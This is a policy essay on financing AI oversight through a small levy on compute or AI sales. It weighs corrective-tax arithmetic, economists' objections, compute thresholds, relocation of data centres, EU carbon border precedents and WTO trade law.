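Suppose an AI developer is considering five training runs. Each costs $10 million and exposes the public to $3 million of expected harm, for example by helping criminals break into computer systems. The runs would bring in revenue of $20 million, $17 million, $14 million, $12 million and $11 million. Without a tax, the developer does all five, because each brings in more than it costs. But the last two make profits of only $2 million and $1 million, less than the $3 million of harm expected from each.

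| Tax per run | Runs | Tax raised | Harm to others | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Nothing | $15 million | $9 million |
| $0.5 million | 5 | $2.5 million | $15 million | $9 million |
| $3 million | 3 | $9 million | $9 million | $12 million |
| $6 million | 2 | $12 million | $6 million | $11 million |
| $11 million | 0 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The net benefit is what the runs earn, minus their cost and the harm. It is highest with a $3 million tax, which equals the harm. A $6 million tax raises more money but stops a run that was worth doing. An $11 million tax stops every run and raises nothing. The $0.5 million tax does not correct for the harm, but it would suit an oversight body, which could count on the income.

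Raising money and reducing risk "pull in opposite directions", according to the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*. A tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, and one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. An oversight body that depended on a tax meant to reduce risk might have to dismiss inspectors because developers were training fewer models, even if the remaining models were the hardest to inspect.

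### Half a per cent

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). A 0.5% levy on that revenue would raise $500 million a year, the top of Curl's range for a body that enforces standards. A 0.05% levy would raise $50 million, the bottom of the range. By comparison, Congress provided up to $10 million for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in fiscal year 2026, according to Faivre and Cen.

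A levy of half a per cent would change very few decisions. Suppose an employer can replace a worker who costs $60,000 a year with AI services that cost $10,000. If the developer passed on the whole levy, the services would cost $50 more. The tax would have to be 500%, a thousand times the levy, for the two to cost the same. The difference is smaller for other employers, but for few is it so small that half a per cent would matter.

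A charge on computing would make little difference to developers either. In the earlier example, companies above the threshold owned 12 million H100 equivalents. Raising $500 million a year from them would require an annual charge of about $42 per H100 equivalent, or roughly half a cent an hour. This would add $137,000, or 0.24%, to the $57.6 million cost of the 60-day training run in the previous section. If companies reduced their computing by the same percentage, the industry would make up the loss in less than a day at its recent rate of growth.

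Slowing AI noticeably would take a much larger tax. If demand had an elasticity of 1, a tax would have to double the price of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to halve their use. Customers would still spend $100 billion a year, but $50 billion of it would be tax, 100 times what the most expensive standards body in Curl's estimates would need.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the Wall Street Journal that a compute tax would raise some money but "would not really make a significant impact". This is a serious objection to funding a universal basic income with the tax, because $500 million divided among roughly 270 million American adults is less than $2 each. But the same sum would pay for a large inspectorate.

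Faivre and Cen point out another advantage of a tax in the United States. Congress can pass one by a simple majority through the budget reconciliation procedure, while most other laws need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. A levy might therefore pass even if a law requiring inspections could not, but there would then be no inspections for the levy to fund.

### The case against taxing inputs

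Many economists object to a compute tax because computing is an input that companies use to make other things, and taxing inputs leads companies to produce things in more wasteful ways. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government should tax what people finally buy rather than the inputs to production.

Suppose a drug company can screen a batch of molecules with $90 of computing or $100 of laboratory work, so it chooses computing. A 20% compute tax raises the cost of computing to $108, and the company switches to the laboratory. The screening then uses $10 more in resources, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the finished drug would not have affected its choice of method.

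Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, compare a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". They would tax AI services sold to consumers and exempt sales to businesses. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, adds that data centres are capital, and that taxing capital tends to reduce investment and therefore wages. He also suggests that the right corrective tax might be negative, meaning a subsidy, because cheaper computing helps inventors whom chip makers never charge. But he is wary of arguments based on side effects, since people can use them to justify almost any policy.

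The Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* rejects the comparison with cigarette taxes, arguing that governments tax smoking to reduce it, but AI also helps with medical research, translation and engineering. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, makes a similar argument about growth. Official forecasts put American productivity growth at only 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035, whereas it often exceeded 3% in the 1960s. ITIF expects AI to help close the gap.

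ITIF also doubts that governments need a new tax to replace lost income taxes. It calculates that labour's share of national income, about 57% in its example, would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. The case for an oversight levy doesn't depend on the need to replace income taxes, because an inspectorate would need money even if AI eliminated no jobs.

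The objections about waste do apply to an oversight levy, but the waste would be tiny. As Albrecht notes, the loss from a tax grows with the square of its rate. If sellers' costs per unit stay the same, a standard approximation for a small tax is:

loss ≈ ½ × demand elasticity × rate² × sales

With an elasticity of 1 and sales of $100 billion, a 0.5% levy would raise $500 million and waste about $1.25 million, or a quarter of a cent for each dollar raised. A 10% tax would waste about $500 million, or roughly five cents per dollar. Exempting business customers would avoid some of the waste, but raising the same amount would require a higher rate on consumers.

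### Exceptions to the rule

The rule against taxing inputs assumes that production doesn't harm outsiders. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) say they have not analysed taxes meant to correct AI's social harms or reduce existential risk. Their case against a compute tax therefore applies to taxes meant to raise revenue, and doesn't rule out charging developers for dangerous training.

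Johnson's case for slowing automation also has some theoretical support. A company that replaces its staff gains, while the workers may be out of work for months. Economists at Dartmouth and MIT concluded that automation should proceed at half its current speed, according to Dartmouth's *Study* (2022). One of them, Nathan Zorzi, said governments should tax automation while workers retrain. Korinek himself, writing with Joseph Stiglitz, has argued that a tax on machines that replace workers can be worthwhile when other ways of helping those workers are costly. But they found that such a tax stops working once machines have made most labour nearly worthless.

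Another exception is monopoly profit. If Nvidia earns far more than it needs to keep investing, Korinek and Lockwood see a good case for taxing the excess. A tax on those profits would affect production less than a tax on every chip, although tax authorities would struggle to tell excess profit from a reward for taking risks.

The existing tax system isn't neutral either. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, according to Ramzanali, though not all of that was for AI. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford pointed out that a company with many workers pays more tax overall than one that does the same business with machines. He would correct that imbalance before taxing compute. Johnson has also called for lower payroll taxes on entry-level jobs, according to MIT News, so he and Brynjolfsson agree on part of the remedy.

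Korinek and Lockwood would reconsider a compute tax if AI systems began to run companies on their own and reinvest most of their earnings. Taxes on wages and consumer spending would then miss much of the economy. In a simple version of their model, the best tax on those systems' capital is about 4% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to discount the future. Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's economic advisory council, but Anthropic had no say in the analysis. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel would tax capital broadly as advanced robots and AI arrive, while Albrecht thinks the usual case against taxing capital this way holds until robots have completely taken over, according to TaxProf Blog.

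### Does more compute mean more danger?

A corrective tax works well for carbon dioxide because a tonne does about the same damage whoever emits it. The harm from an hour of computing depends on its use. Most uses, such as recommending videos, aren't dangerous, but some could help someone attack a hospital. Two identical training runs can also add different amounts of risk, because the first developer to build a model with a dangerous new ability changes what criminals can do, and the tenth may add very little to that.

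Risk may also rise suddenly. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives a simple formula for a task with several steps, all of which must succeed. If a model completes each step with probability *q*, it completes a task of *r* steps with probability *q<sup>r</sup>*. For a 20-step cyberattack, the results would be:

| Success at each step | Success at all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
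| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The formula explains why steady progress can look like a sudden leap on a test that gives no credit for partial success. A cyberattack may likewise fail unless every step succeeds, but attackers can often retry a failed step, which makes weaker models more dangerous than the table implies. A flat tax on each operation would charge too much for early improvements and too little for the last ones.

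Each year, better software makes compute a poorer guide to how dangerous a model is. Suppose the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>25</sup> in two years, so its developer would owe a quarter of the tax for an equally dangerous model. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) treats a tax on operations as a way to penalize inefficiency, which makes sense if the harm is electricity use. But if the harm is misuse, the tax would reward developers for finding ways to build the same dangerous model with fewer operations.

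Developers can also get more from a model without a larger training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four ways to reach leading abilities while staying under a legal threshold for training compute:

- adapting a smaller model that someone has already trained
- reusing parts of existing models
- expanding an existing model
- letting the model use more computing when it answers

None of the legal thresholds it reviews covers computing used to run a model.

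According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some researchers support compute thresholds if regulators design them well, others reject them as a poor measure of risk, and a third group would use them only alongside better measures. Regulators can measure training compute fairly reliably. Data on how people use a model may be a better guide to its risks but are harder to collect.

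A government could measure compute perfectly and still not know what tax rate to charge. If a training run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the corrective tax would be $100 million, but if the chance were 1 in a million, it would be only $1 million. Nobody can reliably tell these probabilities apart in advance, and Faivre and Cen call such estimates "inherently speculative".

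### Charging more for riskier models

Governments could still try to aim a levy at the models that worry them most, for example by charging only for training above a threshold such as the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> operations. This would spare most ordinary computing, but developers just above the threshold could easily avoid a flat fee. If the fee were $3 million, a developer planning 1.05 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations could cut the run by 5% and save the whole amount. If the charge were instead $1 million for each 10<sup>25</sup> operations above the threshold, the same cut would save only $50,000, and a developer using 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would still owe $3 million.

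Developers could still stay under the threshold by splitting a training run between companies or starting from an existing model. To prevent this, the threshold could apply to all the computing that went into a model, including its earlier versions. A threshold that rose with the largest training runs would keep the number of payers small, but a company could then match last year's most dangerous model without paying.

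Faivre and Cen suggest another option, which is to reduce the tax for developers whose models do well on tests of safety, fairness or privacy. They warn that companies may learn to pass the tests without making their models much safer, so officials would have to keep changing the tests.

An apportioned levy would let an oversight body offer such a discount without losing income. Suppose three developers, each with $20 billion in revenue, share a $100 million budget, so each owes $33.3 million. The body then counts only half the revenue of any developer that passes its tests. If one passes, it owes $20 million and the other two owe $40 million each. If all three pass, each owes $33.3 million again. With a fixed rate, the same discount would halve the body's income once all three had passed.

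The discount would be a weak incentive, though. It would save the first developer $13.3 million, about six hours of sales. That might pay for some extra testing, but it would hardly persuade a company to delay a new model by three months. A discount large enough to do that would need a far larger levy.

A more practical option is to charge for the inspection work each model requires, because the body can record inspectors' days but can't measure the probability of a catastrophe. If inspectors cost $2,000 a day, a powerful model that takes 1,000 days would cost $2 million to inspect, and a simpler one that takes 50 days would cost $100,000. Training compute could provide a rough estimate of the workload before an inspection starts. However, developers would have a reason to oppose thorough inspections, because they would pay for every extra day. The body could reduce this incentive by setting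 standard fees in advance for each class of model.

### When payment looks like permission

Faivre and Cen warn that a developer that pays a tax on risky training might treat it as a "moral license" to carry on as before. They also think it may be wrong to put any price on some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, because a price suggests that a certain amount is acceptable.

An experiment at day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, shows how this can happen (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000). When six centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, the number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have felt less guilty once they could pay for being late. Companies may not think like parents, but their lawyers and lobbyists could similarly argue that the levy pays for the risks a company takes.

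A small levy could do more harm than good if governments presented it as a charge for risk. At 0.5% of revenue, it would be too low to discourage dangerous training, yet a developer could cite its payments in its defense after an accident. Governments could reduce this problem by describing the levy as the cost of inspection and stating in the law that payment gives no protection from fines or lawsuits. Inspectors would also need the power to stop a developer from releasing an unsafe model, however much it had paid.

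## Data centres that move abroad, and charges at the border

A levy on computing brings in money only if the computing stays where governments can charge for it. Critics of AI taxes warn that developers would move to compute havens, which attract data centres by staying outside a levy or regulation. A heavy tax could move a lot of computing, though a levy just large enough to pay for oversight would probably move very little. Governments could respond by charging for AI services from abroad, much as the EU now charges for the carbon emitted in making imported steel.

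### What decides where data centres go

Taxes affect where companies put their computers. In 2009 Microsoft moved its new Azure cloud service out of a data centre in Washington State, blaming a change in local tax laws. The state had decided that data centres did not qualify for a sales tax exemption. Legislators created a new exemption for them in 2010.

More than 30 American states now exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. In 2019 Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using its exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. By contrast, the economist Timothy Bartik concluded in 2018, after reviewing 30 studies, that business incentives typically change the decisions of only 2–25% of the companies that receive them.

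Data centres may well be more sensitive to tax than other businesses, because their equipment is expensive and needs replacing every few years. But the auditors could not observe what companies would have done without Virginia's tax exemption. Virginia was also competing with states that offered the same exemption, so it had more to lose by charging the tax alone than it would have had if every state had charged it.

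An oversight levy would be much smaller than these taxes. A company that buys 20,000 H100 chips at $25,000 each saves $30 million by avoiding a 6% sales tax. Its share of a $100 million oversight budget, at the earlier rate of $8.33 per chip a year, would be about $833,000 over five years.

Electricity can influence where companies build data centres more than tax does. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much power and land, and many companies built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, instead. Singapore began accepting applications again in 2022, with strict limits.

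In the Gulf, companies also need American permission to buy chips. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, enough for about 2.5 million chips at 2 kilowatts each. That November the US Commerce Department authorized the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each. A Gulf state could therefore offer cheap power and no levy and still be unable to fill its data centres if the US didn't approve enough chips.

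Companies can't easily move a data centre once they have built it. In Ohio, for example, large data centres must commit for up to 12 years to paying for at least 85% of the electricity capacity they reserve, even if they use less, according to Faivre and Cen. A levy would therefore affect where companies build new data centres more than whether they move existing ones.

Training is the easiest work to move abroad, because no customer is waiting for an answer. Serving customers from far away adds only a short delay. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel 10,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, while a chatbot may spend several seconds or minutes on an answer. The delay matters more for spoken conversation or controlling a robot. Some hospitals, banks and governments also require their data to stay in the country.

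Most of the world's AI compute is already in the United States, so if the country stayed outside a levy, developers would not need to move to the Gulf or South-East Asia to avoid it.

### A 1% levy and the price of power

The 60-day training run in the earlier example used 20,000 H100s, $57.6 million of computing and about 40 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. Suppose the developer could move it from a country where electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour to one where it costs 5 cents:

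| Item | Amount for the run |
|---|---|
| Saving from cheaper electricity | $1.2 million |
| 1% levy on the computing | $576,000 |
| Share of a $100 million oversight budget | $27,000 |
| Cost of one day's delay, at $2 per chip-hour | $960,000 |

The 1% levy costs as much as paying 1.4 cents more per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Electricity prices already differ by more than that between countries, and companies still build in expensive places such as Frankfurt and London to be near customers and network connections. A developer that moved to avoid the levy would lose more than it saved if the move delayed training by one day.

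If the United States stayed out and the rate for everyone else rose to $33.33 per chip, the run's share of the oversight budget would still be only about $110,000. But a 15% tax like Chicago's would cost more than twice as much as all the run's electricity at the higher price.

Even a small levy could determine which of two otherwise equal sites a company chooses. A bigger worry is that developers would move abroad to avoid inspections. A company that expected an inspection to delay its model by three months might move even if there were no levy, and a border charge on computing would not bring it back.

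### How the EU charges for carbon at the border

Since 2005, the EU has made factories and power stations pay for their carbon dioxide emissions through permits that companies can trade. It gave heavy industry many of its permits for free, to protect it from competitors in countries where emissions cost less. The EU designed its carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) to replace those free permits, according to *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026).

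A border adjustment is a charge on imports equal to the one that domestic producers pay. The CBAM covers iron and steel, cement, aluminium, fertilizers, electricity and hydrogen. It works as follows:

1. The importer registers and declares the emissions from making the goods. If the foreign factory does not supply verified figures, the importer uses default values set by the European Commission.
2. The importer buys a certificate for each tonne of emissions. The price follows auctions of EU permits and was €75.36 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates*.
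3. The importer deducts any carbon price that the factory has already paid abroad, which reduces the number of certificates it needs.
4. The importer hands over the certificates the following year.

Suppose an importer brings in 1,000 tonnes of steel, and the factory emitted 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide to make it. At €75.36 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the full charge would be €150,720. If the factory had already paid €10 per tonne at home, the importer would owe €130,720.

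For now the charge is much lower, because EU producers still receive most of their permits free. In 2026, an importer whose supplier matches the EU's emissions benchmark owes for 2.5% of the emissions. For this steel, the charge would be about €3,800 before any deduction. The share rises each year and reaches 100% in 2034.

Importers have owed these charges since January 2026 but can't buy certificates until February 2027, so it is too early to know how many will pay or how much trade will shift. In November 2026 the Commission explained how importers could deduct carbon prices paid in countries including China, India, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom. They can use a default price or an independently certified one, and must subtract from the deduction any refunds or free permits the factory received (Haas 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*).

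On 1 December the European Parliament and national governments agreed to extend the EU's carbon border charge to 417 products made largely of steel or aluminium, starting in 2028. Without the extension, a manufacturer could avoid the charge by using untaxed steel abroad and shipping the finished product to Europe. The extension would raise the value of the imports covered from €111 billion to €265 billion a year, according to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reported that the deal would also allow temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances".

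For its carbon border charge, the EU chose products for which carbon makes up at least 5% of the total cost. An oversight levy of half a per cent on AI services would be far below that, which suggests that a border charge would not be worth the trouble.

India and South Africa have repeatedly objected that the EU is imposing its carbon price on other countries, and the dispute flared up again at the COP30 climate summit in 2025, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). Russia began a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) that year. But the deduction for carbon prices already paid abroad gives governments a reason to charge for carbon themselves, because they can keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. A border charge on AI could encourage countries to adopt an oversight levy in the same way.

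### The foreign airlines that refused to pay

The EU had less success when it tried to charge foreign airlines. From January 2012 it required permits for the emissions of every flight that landed in or left the EU, including emissions outside European airspace. American airlines had challenged the rule, but the EU's highest court upheld it in December 2011.

China told its airlines not to take part. In February 2012 more than 20 governments, including China, India, Russia and the United States, met in Moscow and agreed on a list of possible countermeasures. Airbus said China was holding up aircraft orders. In November the Commission proposed suspending the charge on flights to and from other continents, and the US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines from complying.

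The Commission said the suspension would give the UN's aviation agency time to agree on a global scheme. In 2016 the agency adopted the global offsetting scheme that airlines now cite in their campaign against premium ticket taxes. The EU still charges for flights within Europe.

The carbon border charge is harder for foreign governments to block because the EU bills importers in Europe. China could forbid Air China to buy permits, but it has no such power over a German company buying certificates for Chinese steel. A government could likewise charge an AI levy to local businesses that buy foreign AI services. Consumers would be harder to bill, so the government would still need the developer, an app store or a payment company to collect the levy from them.

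### The computing behind an imported answer

Customs officers can weigh imported steel, but no goods cross the border when someone in Paris uses an AI model running in a data centre in Abu Dhabi. To copy the carbon charge, France would need to know how much computing was used to produce each answer, and add a share of the computing used to train the model.

Suppose the training run in the earlier example took place in a haven, and France wanted to collect the 1% levy the developer had avoided. If French customers accounted for 10% of all use of the model, France could claim 10% of the $576,000 levy, or $57,600. But the model might stay in use for years, so France would have to guess its total use when it sent the first bill. If five countries each charged the full levy instead of a share, the developer would pay it five times.

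Developers could report the figures, and governments could use high default values for those that refused. The IOPC Funds got Panama to report its oil by sending estimated invoices, so this might sometimes work. However, officials would need to verify computing in a country that had refused to join the levy and might not let inspectors in. A product could also combine several developers' models, each with its own training history. Collecting the $57,600 would therefore take a lot of work.

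### Charging where the customer is

VAT avoids the problem because governments charge it on the price and don't need to know how a company produced the service. Since 2003, companies outside the EU have had to charge VAT on digital services they sell to European consumers. They work out where a customer lives from evidence such as the billing address, bank details and IP address. A company can register in one EU country and file a single return, and that country passes the tax on to the others. Business customers usually report the VAT themselves.

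A levy on AI sales could work the same way, except that the money would go to the oversight body. Moving the data centre would not change the amount owed, and few customers would bother to pretend they live elsewhere. If member countries bought $30 billion of AI services a year, a $100 million levy would be 0.33% of sales, or about 7 cents on a $20 subscription.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) uses an economic model to compare a levy on the value of AI used in the home country with a tax tied to the location of the servers. As the share of AI computing done in the home country falls from 100% to 20%, the levy continues to raise about 3.7% of national output, while the tax would lose revenue. This result follows mostly from how the model defines the levy, so it shows why the levy should work but is not evidence of how companies would behave.

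Charging by customer location misses models that developers train and use entirely abroad. If a developer trained a dangerous model in a haven and used it only for its own research, member countries would have no sale to charge.

That gap matters more for inspection than for funding, because the developer would still pay its share of the budget on the models it sold. To learn about the models it did not sell, governments would need a separate rule, such as one requiring any developer that sells AI services in their countries to report all its large training runs.

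### What trade law allows

WTO rules on services let each country choose which markets to open to foreign companies. Where a country has promised equal treatment, it can't treat foreign suppliers worse than its own. It must also generally treat suppliers from all WTO members alike.

A levy on all AI sales, whether the developer is local or foreign, would be easier to defend than a charge on imports alone. It could still discriminate in practice if the threshold caught only foreign companies, which is the American complaint about digital services taxes. Exempting developers from countries that had joined the levy could also be hard to defend, so it would be safer to copy the CBAM and deduct what a company had paid elsewhere, whatever its nationality.

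Until March 2026, WTO members had also agreed not to impose customs duties on "electronic transmissions". They adopted this moratorium in 1998 and kept renewing it, but never agreed on what it covered. Some developing countries thought it protected only the signal that carried a film, for example, while others thought it protected the film too. It lapsed because Brazil and Turkey wanted to renew it for two years and the United States wanted almost five, according to *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026).

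Groups of countries have since made their own commitments. In March, 67 WTO members agreed on a way to apply an e-commerce agreement that permanently bans such duties between them. The United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan have questioned the agreement's status at the WTO, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Another group of 23 promised that, from 8 May, they would not charge each other these duties.

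The general moratorium has not returned. In late November the WTO's director-general said that substantive talks had not resumed in any area of negotiation, and ministers are not due to meet again until 2028 (WTO, *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial*, 2026).

The lapse has a limited effect, because the moratorium was a political promise that countries could not enforce through WTO disputes, and because duties on digital services are hard to collect. Officials would have to decide where a service came from, what it was worth and when it crossed the border. Jose notes that governments might in practice tax sales or consumption instead, and such a charge might count as an internal tax. A VAT-style levy would therefore have a good chance of being legal even if members revived the moratorium. A charge only on foreign AI services would look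 much more like a customs duty.

Winning a legal argument may not protect a country from retaliation. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, so a government that loses a dispute can appeal and leave the case unresolved.

### Withholding chips or customers

Countries that adopted an AI levy could form a club and deny some benefit to those that stayed out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricted its members' trade with non-members in the chemicals it covered. Every country eventually joined, though the trade restrictions were only part of the reason. Members also paid poorer countries to switch to safer chemicals.

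The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar club for climate policy in 2015. In his model, most regions joined when the club put a small tariff on all goods from non-members, while an agreement without penalties achieved little. His proposal included changing trade law to forbid retaliation against the club, a change that an AI club could not count on.

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its AI regulation. Members would begin with a registry of individually numbered chips, then add random audits. They could also make collecting the levy a condition of membership. That would give potential havens a strong incentive to collect it, because they can't attract AI developers without chips.

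But the club would need American support. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip exports to most countries while giving 18 partners much freer access. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before its main requirements took effect. The United States could revive a similar rule and make paying a levy one of the conditions for access, but no other country could do so with the same effect. And if the United States itself refused to pay, no one could withhold chips from it. Smuggling would also weaken the threat to cut off countries that don't pay.

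A club could instead require developers to pay the levy before selling AI services in any member country. This would work without American support if the members' combined market were large enough. At a rate of 0.33%, a developer that earned $10 billion a year there would owe about $33 million, far less than it would lose by leaving.

If a developer refused, carrying out the threat would also hurt the members, because their companies and citizens would lose access to its AI models. In 2024 Meta withheld one of its models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Developers are more likely to withhold models over inspections than over a levy of a third of a per cent.

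Members would also need to agree in advance how to respond if the United States retaliated against one of them. Canada faced the United States alone over its digital services tax and gave in after two days. A 2023 EU law lets the bloc impose tariffs and other restrictions on a country that uses trade threats to change EU policies. A club could adopt a similar arrangement for all its members.
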